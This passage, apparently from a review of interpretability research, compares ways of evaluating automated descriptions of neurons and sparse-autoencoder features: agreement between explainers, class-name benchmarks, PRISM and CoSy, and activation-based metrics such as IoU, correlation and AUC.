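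The plausibility score is useful because it can be low even when agreement is high. Colin and colleagues give the example of a feature that "stingray's bulging eyes" describes better than "stingray". If every participant had written "stingray", agreement would have been perfect, but the description would still have been too broad. Agreement and plausibility had a correlation of 0.80 across the six models, but six models are too few to establish how closely the two are related (p = 0.059).

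People's confidence was a poor substitute for measuring agreement or plausibility. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, which had the lowest agreement and the second-lowest plausibility. Colin and colleagues suggest that low confidence with low agreement points to an ambiguous feature, while high confidence with low plausibility points to a convincing misreading.

They also checked whether the features were repeatable by training a second SAE on each model with a new random seed. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Between 50% and 84% of the original features had a match, depending on the model. The second SAE can't be used to confirm the explanation of an unmatched feature, because it has no equivalent feature to explain. DINOv2 had the most repeatable features of the six models, at 83.7%, but this did not make them easy to understand.

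### What disagreement can mean

When two explainers disagree about a feature, one of them may be wrong. But single units often respond to several unrelated things, and each explainer may have found a different one, so two lists with no exact overlap can both be correct but incomplete. The feature may also have no coherent meaning, in which case each explainer has invented a pattern. The DECODE case study put between 43% and 46% of all features in this last category, but the exact share is uncertain because most of the labels came from a classifier that imitated the experts poorly.

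Checking each explainer's words against the other's examples can help distinguish these cases. If "cooking terms" fits the first explainer's texts and "legal terms" fits the second's, both descriptions are probably right, and a combined list would be better than either. If both explainers saw the same texts and only "cooking terms" fits them, the second explainer made a mistake. If neither phrase fits, more examples may reveal a pattern that both explainers missed, or confirm that there is none.

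A feature can also have different meanings in different kinds of text, so it may legitimately receive different scores on Wikipedia and on computer code, as Van der Ben and colleagues point out. But they found that scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text. The ten features with the best simulation scores in one collection overlapped with the ten best in the other at only 0.68 times the chance level. Specialised features are unlikely to explain that result, so it would be wrong to attribute every difference to multiple meanings.

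Low agreement is most informative when both explainers describe the same property of a unit using the same examples, each produces nearly the same list on every run, and the measure counts synonyms as matches. In that case, at least one list must be wrong or incomplete. Low agreement is less informative when one explainer describes what activates a unit and the other describes how the unit affects the model's output, because the two lists can differ and both be right.

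High agreement means little when unrelated lists would score almost as high, or when the explainers share a vocabulary, a language model or a misleading set of examples. It means more when methods with different weaknesses produce the same specific answer from separate evidence. Even then, agreement concerns only the description of a feature. One expert using DECODE found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own feature. Both descriptions were accurate, but the division between the features was arbitrary, and explainers that describe one feature at a time could agree completely without revealing this.

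## Known labels and tests on the model itself

Explainers can agree on a wrong description, so researchers also test them on neurons whose correct description they already know, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where the class names serve as the reference list. For most other neurons, nobody knows the correct description in advance, so researchers can compare an explainer's description with the neuron's behaviour instead of with other words.

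### Class names as the answer

Oikarinen and Weng used the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, to compare CLIP-Dissect with two earlier methods, MILAN and Network Dissection. MILAN writes free-form descriptions, while Network Dissection picks a label from Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked concepts pixel by pixel. They scored each method by the cosine similarity between a neuron's label and its class name, averaged over all the neurons, using CLIP's text encoder and, separately, all-mpnet-base-v2 (mpnet).

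| Explainer | Vocabulary | CLIP cosine | mpnet cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden labels | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | none | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden labels | 0.739 | 0.420 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 common words | 0.746 | 0.416 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect | the 1,000 class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

Only the vocabulary differs between the four CLIP-Dissect rows, yet the mpnet cosine ranges from 0.416 to 0.975. When the vocabulary was the list of 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect chose the right name for 95.0% of neurons. It even found the right breed for 46 of the 118 dog-breed neurons using images from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs. Hidden neurons have no such list of possible answers, so these 2022 results are weak evidence of how well CLIP-Dissect describes them.

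The averages also show how high wrong labels can score. An exact match has a cosine of 1, so the 5% of neurons with a wrong class name must have averaged about 0.80 with CLIP and 0.49 with mpnet. Many of these labels were probably near misses, such as a similar breed of dog. With CLIP, wrong class names still scored slightly higher on average than labels from the 20,000 common words.

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, object that this evaluation favours methods with a fixed vocabulary, because the vocabulary can contain the class name or something close to it. Their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, captions the images that most activate a neuron, has GPT-3.5 summarise the captions into five candidate descriptions, and uses generated images to choose among them. On output neurons, they compared it only with MILAN, which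 also produces free-form descriptions. The mpnet cosine similarity was 0.459 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.279 for MILAN.

The objection clearly applies to the score of 0.975. It is less convincing for the 20,000 common words, which are not specific to ImageNet. With that vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.526, still higher than Describe-and-Dissect. Comparing scores across the two papers seems fair because both report the same scores for MILAN.

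People nevertheless preferred Describe-and-Dissect for hidden neurons. Bai and colleagues showed four descriptions of each neuron to raters, who chose Describe-and-Dissect's as the best 51% of the time for ResNet-50, compared with 23% for CLIP-Dissect. Closeness to the class names in the last layer did not predict which method people preferred in earlier layers.

### Borrowed reference descriptions

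Hidden neurons have no class names, so some studies use another explainer's descriptions as the reference. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of prompting GPT-3.5 to explain neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. OpenAI had already published GPT-4's descriptions of the same neurons, and the study scored each GPT-3.5 description by its cosine similarity to GPT-4's. Averaged over four groups of neurons, the score was 0.847 for OpenAI's original prompt and between 0.872 and 0.880 for the four new prompts.

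Lee and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's descriptions are not ground truth, so they concentrated on neurons whose activity those descriptions had predicted well. But on randomly chosen neurons, most of which GPT-4 had not explained well, the five prompts still had average scores between 0.82 and 0.85. A score in this range means that GPT-3.5's description was similar to GPT-4's, which can happen whether or not GPT-4 was right.

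Human descriptions can serve as the reference instead. The MILAN paper collected three for each of many neurons. Bai and colleagues compared three explainers with these descriptions on 103 neurons, choosing only neurons that at least two of the three people had described similarly. They also tested a dummy explainer that labelled every neuron "depictions".

| Measure | Describe-and-Dissect | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | "depictions" | Between people |
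|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine | 0.777 | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| mpnet cosine | 0.109 | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.250 | 0.122 |
| BERTScore | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.854 | 0.848 |

The dummy beat all three explainers on every measure. With mpnet, it was twice as close to the human descriptions as those descriptions were to one another. The two encoders ranked the real explainers in opposite orders, so the choice of encoder determines which of them scores best.

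Bai and colleagues conclude that these human descriptions are too noisy to use for comparing explainers. The raw similarity score is also at fault. Subtracting a baseline from mismatched neurons would have given the dummy a score of exactly zero, because "depictions" scores the same on average whichever neuron's human descriptions it is paired with. The same correction might show that the real explainers' descriptions contain some information about individual neurons, although the low agreement between people limits how much it could detect.

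### Neurons without one right answer

A cleaner set of human descriptions would not fully solve the problem. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, argue that comparing a description with a "correct" one assumes that each neuron has a single correct description and that researchers can find it. Many real neurons respond to several unrelated things, and others respond to graphical patterns that are hard to put into words. If a neuron responds to both cats and car bonnets but the reference description mentions only cats, an explainer would score lower for correctly naming the bonnets.

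*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each feature of a language model five descriptions instead of one, to capture multiple meanings. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the feature's activations, embeds them, and sorts them into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts. OpenAI had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

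The researchers tested each description on the model by collecting generated texts that fit it and comparing the feature's response to these texts with its response to control texts. Their main score, AUC, is the probability that a random fitting text activates the feature more than a random control text, so 0.5 is chance level. The table shows the averages for GPT-2 XL.

| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
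|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written from random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Borrowed from other features | 0.65 | 0.52 |

OpenAI's single descriptions scored 0.64 on the same test. PRISM's 0.85 is the score for the best of five descriptions, which gives it an advantage over a method with only one. The best of five borrowed descriptions scored 0.65, so PRISM's real gain is 0.20. PRISM's average description is about as good as OpenAI's single one.

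A high score for the best description doesn't show that the feature has five meanings, because only one description has to fit. PRISM's gain also depended on the model. On features from two sparse autoencoders, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.57 and 0.54, compared with 0.57 and 0.58 for a rival method with one description per feature. PRISM measures how many meanings a feature has by averaging the cosine similarities between the feature's five descriptions, so this measure has the same problems of interpretation as other encoder scores.

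### Comparing what the words pick out

Researchers can also compare descriptions by the inputs they apply to. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) treat each concept as a question about an input, such as whether a doctor's note describes an elderly patient. A language model answers the question for every note, which gives the concept a column of ones and zeros. The correlation between two columns measures how closely the concepts match in the inputs they apply to, even if their wording differs.

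Suppose that, in ten photographs of rooms, four contain both a stove and an oven, one contains only a stove, one contains only an oven, and four contain neither. Each object appears in five photographs, so the correlation is

(4 × 4 − 1 × 1) / √(5 × 5 × 5 × 5) = 15/25 = 0.6

If a study counted two concepts as the same whenever their correlation was above 0.5 in absolute value, "stove" and "oven" would match. "Refrigerator" and "fridge" would have a correlation of 1 as long as the annotator answered consistently. The comparison doesn't need a text encoder, and it can match a single-word concept with one phrased as a sentence.

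Whether it makes sense to ignore the sign of the correlation depends on how the concepts are used. "Symmetric" and "asymmetric" have opposite answers for every image, so their correlation is −1, which counts as a perfect match if the sign is ignored. The two are interchangeable in Feng and colleagues' models, because the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the answers and a negative weight on one concept can replace a positive weight on the other. But ignoring the sign doesn't make sense when the concepts describe what activates a neuron, because the two descriptions contradict each other.

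The result also depends on the inputs. For example, "fish" and "water" would have a correlation of 1 if every photograph showed both or neither. Another risk is that language models can label concepts incorrectly, as Feng and colleagues warn.

Feng and colleagues also prefer yes-or-no answers to graded ones. In their example, a person would answer 0 when asked whether a bird without a gray breast has one, but a graded system might return 0.2 because the breast is blue or the head is gray. Such graded answers would reintroduce loose associations into a comparison meant to avoid them.

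### Scoring a description against the neuron

Correlating two concepts still compares one description with another. Replacing one of the two columns with the neuron's activations tests the description against the model. Oikarinen and colleagues show that 19 earlier evaluations fit this pattern. Each uses a formula to compare a list of the neuron's activations with a list of which inputs contain the described concept.

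Their example is a neuron that responds only to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron activates for the dogs and the cat. In their framework, recall is the share of activating images that fit the description, and precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron. The last column below gives the cosine similarity of the same lists of ones and zeros.

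| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

When the correct label is "pet", recall gives the same score to the overly general "animal", and precision gives the same score to the overly specific "dog" and "cat". IoU (intersection over union) and cosine both score "pet" higher than the other three.

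These names are easy to confuse with the measures for word lists. IoU is another name for the Jaccard index, but here it measures the overlap between sets of images. As word lists, "pet" and "animal" have a Jaccard index of 0, but the sets of images they describe have an IoU of 0.5. The cosine here compares two lists of numbers about the same six images, not two text embeddings, so a study that reports a cosine of 0.71 should state what the two vectors contain.

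Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests for 18 metrics. In the missing-labels test, they randomly removed half of the labels that marked a concept as present, which made the correct concept too specific. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of these labels by adding them to random inputs, which made it too general. A good metric should give the altered concept a lower score than the original. The table shows how often the score fell for eight of the metrics, averaged over vision and language models. To pass, a metric had to exceed 90% in both tests, on these models and on simulated neurons.

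| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | pass |
| Cosine | 99% | 99% | pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fail |
| AUC, predicting the concept from the activation | 53% | 100% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | fail |

AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. Mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. Of the 18 metrics, only the five marked as passes succeeded, and two others were borderline. Replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories gave nearly the same results.

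Most of the failures occur because many neurons respond to only a few inputs. Suppose a neuron responds only to the 10 photographs of cats in a set of 10,000, and equally strongly to each. An explainer calls it a "black cat" neuron, which fits five of the 10. The IoU is 5/10, or 0.5. AUC compares each black cat photograph with each of the 9,995 photographs that don't show a black cat. Each black cat activates the neuron more strongly than 9,990 of them do and ties with the other five cats. Counting a tie as half, the AUC is 9,992.5/9,995, or 0.99975, even though the description misses half of the neuron's activity.

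The weakness of recall as a measure also affects human ratings. The people who preferred Describe-and-Dissect saw only the ten images that most activated each neuron, so they could not penalise a description that also fitted many images to which the neuron did not respond. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, such ratings measure only recall, so "animal" would score as well as "pet" for a neuron that responds to pets.

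In this framework, class names are more useful for testing metrics than as targets for text similarity. Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons with known concepts, scored both correct and incorrect labels against their activations, and checked whether the correct labels scored highest. Because the labels are scored against activations, a wrong label gets no credit for sounding like the right one. On a scale where random guessing gets about 0 and a perfect metric gets 1, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU 0.81, AUC in the direction shown in the table 0.76, and mean activation difference 0.70. Correlation is probably a safer choice than cosine, which is very sensitive to the neuron's average activation.

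A good metric must pass both checks, but passing them does not guarantee that it is reliable. The scores also depend on the test inputs and on accurate concept labels. The framework covers only what activates a neuron. A description could predict a neuron's activity perfectly without explaining how the neuron affects the model's output.

### Testing on generated images

There may be no labelled images for a free-form description such as "colorful festive settings". *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator to make pictures from the description, then records how strongly the neuron responds to them and to a control set of ordinary photographs. It compares the two sets of responses with AUC and with the difference in mean activation divided by the standard deviation of the control responses.

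The CoSy paper tests its method on output neurons of ResNet-18. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and a mean activation difference of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for randomly chosen classes. CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct description from an unrelated one. The comparison doesn't show whether it can distinguish "cat" from "black cat", because a random class usually differs from the correct one by much more than that.

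AUC and mean activation difference are also the two metrics that failed the missing-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that tests with generated images are largely limited to such metrics. If the description is "cat", such a test labels only the generated pictures as cats, although the control photographs may contain cats too. A metric that responds to missing labels would therefore give a correct description too low a score. AUC and mean activation difference avoid this problem, but for the same reason they hardly penalise descriptions that are too narrow.

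Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two remedies. Researchers can use generated images to measure precision and ordinary images to measure recall, then combine the two into an F1 score. Or they can have another model label the concept in every image, including the control photographs.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* adapts CoSy to text and keeps both metrics. Its main text describes them as complementary and does not discuss the missing-labels problem. The problem matters for PRISM because dividing a feature's excerpts into five clusters tends to produce narrower descriptions, and AUC hardly penalises narrowness. Some tolerance of narrowness is reasonable, since each description is meant to cover only part of what the feature responds to. A stricter test would count an input as a match if it fitted any of the five descriptions, then calculate F1 or IoU for the whole set. That would show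 how much of the feature's activity the descriptions cover together and how often they apply when the feature is inactive.

### Predicting and changing behaviour

Another way to test a description is to use it to predict what the model will do. Lee and colleagues used a version that OpenAI had developed for neurons. A language model reads the description and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token of an unseen text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A low score can mean that the description is wrong, or that the language model failed to apply a correct description.

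The results also depend on the choice of texts. Half the texts in OpenAI's sample were the ones that activated the neuron most. Correlation passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' checks on ordinary samples, but on samples like OpenAI's it detected the extra labels for only 60% of neurons. Such samples contain too few of the texts that would show that a description is too general.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole classifiers. A language model receives a concept-based explanation and predicts the classifier's outputs. Unlike a neuron-level correlation, this tests whether the explanation is useful to a reader. A capable language model can often guess the output from the input alone, so the result must be compared with predictions made without the explanation. A reader may also predict the output correctly from concepts that only occur alongside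 the ones the classifier uses.

Intervention tests address this problem by changing the concepts inside the model. When Shi and colleagues strengthened the concepts that an object detector had found, accuracy on ImageNet was 87.1%, compared with 81.1% for shuffled concepts. Using the right names therefore improved the classifier's accuracy, even though repeated versions of its vocabulary had a soft Jaccard index of only 0.48.

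The intervention shows that the rest of the classifier uses a concept's unit in a way that matches its name. It does not show that the unit normally becomes active when the concept is present, because the researchers set its strength. Part of the gain may have come from the object detector detecting things that the classifier had missed. A classifier built around named concepts has a unit for each one, but changing a neuron in an ordinary network may affect several concepts.

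### Do similar words pass the same tests?

Text similarity would be a useful shortcut if it ranked explanations in the same order as tests on the model. Lee and colleagues provide some evidence by scoring their five prompts in several ways. The table shows the results with GPT-3.5 as the explainer. The original prompt lists every token with its activation, and the others present the same texts more simply. The human ratings run from 1 to 5.

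| Prompt | Predicting activations | Similarity to GPT-4's description | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.172 | 0.847 | 3.49 |
| List of the most activating tokens | 0.212 | 0.880 | 4.31 |
| Brackets around those tokens | 0.189 | 0.873 | 4.05 |
| Brackets and list | 0.207 | 0.880 | 4.20 |
| Brackets and list with activations | 0.197 | 0.872 | 3.84 |

Text similarity has a rank correlation of 0.8 with the prediction test and 0.9 with the human ratings. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since two random orderings of five prompts would have a correlation of at least 0.8 about 7% of the time. The raters were also five of the paper's authors, although they did not know which prompt produced which description.

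The pattern did not hold with GPT-4 as the explainer. Lee and colleagues measured text similarity on 19 artificial activation patterns with known answers, and its rank correlation across prompts with the prediction test on real neurons was −0.3. The prompts scored almost the same on the prediction test, so their order on that test may be due to chance. Text similarity may therefore detect a clearly worse prompt, such as the original one with GPT-3.5, but be unable to rank prompts of similar quality.

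Van der Ben and colleagues found that nearly identical descriptions of the same feature could get very different test scores, so even a strong correlation between averages would not justify trusting the score for a single description.

Bai and colleagues tested the link for individual neurons more directly. For each class in three other image datasets, they searched a late hidden layer of ResNet-50 for the neuron whose description was closest to the class name. They measured how well that neuron's activation separated images of the class from the rest. The average AUC was 0.70 to 0.74 with Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions and 0.59 to 0.65 with MILAN's.

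Choosing neurons by similar wording therefore found ones that responded to the class more often than chance, and it worked better with the explainer whose descriptions had also been closer to the class names in the last layer. But at an AUC of 0.70, a random image from outside the class still activated the neuron more strongly than a random image from the class in about 30% of comparisons. Comparing the chosen neuron with the best one in the layer would show whether the description had led to the wrong neuron or no single neuron in the layer responded reliably to the class.
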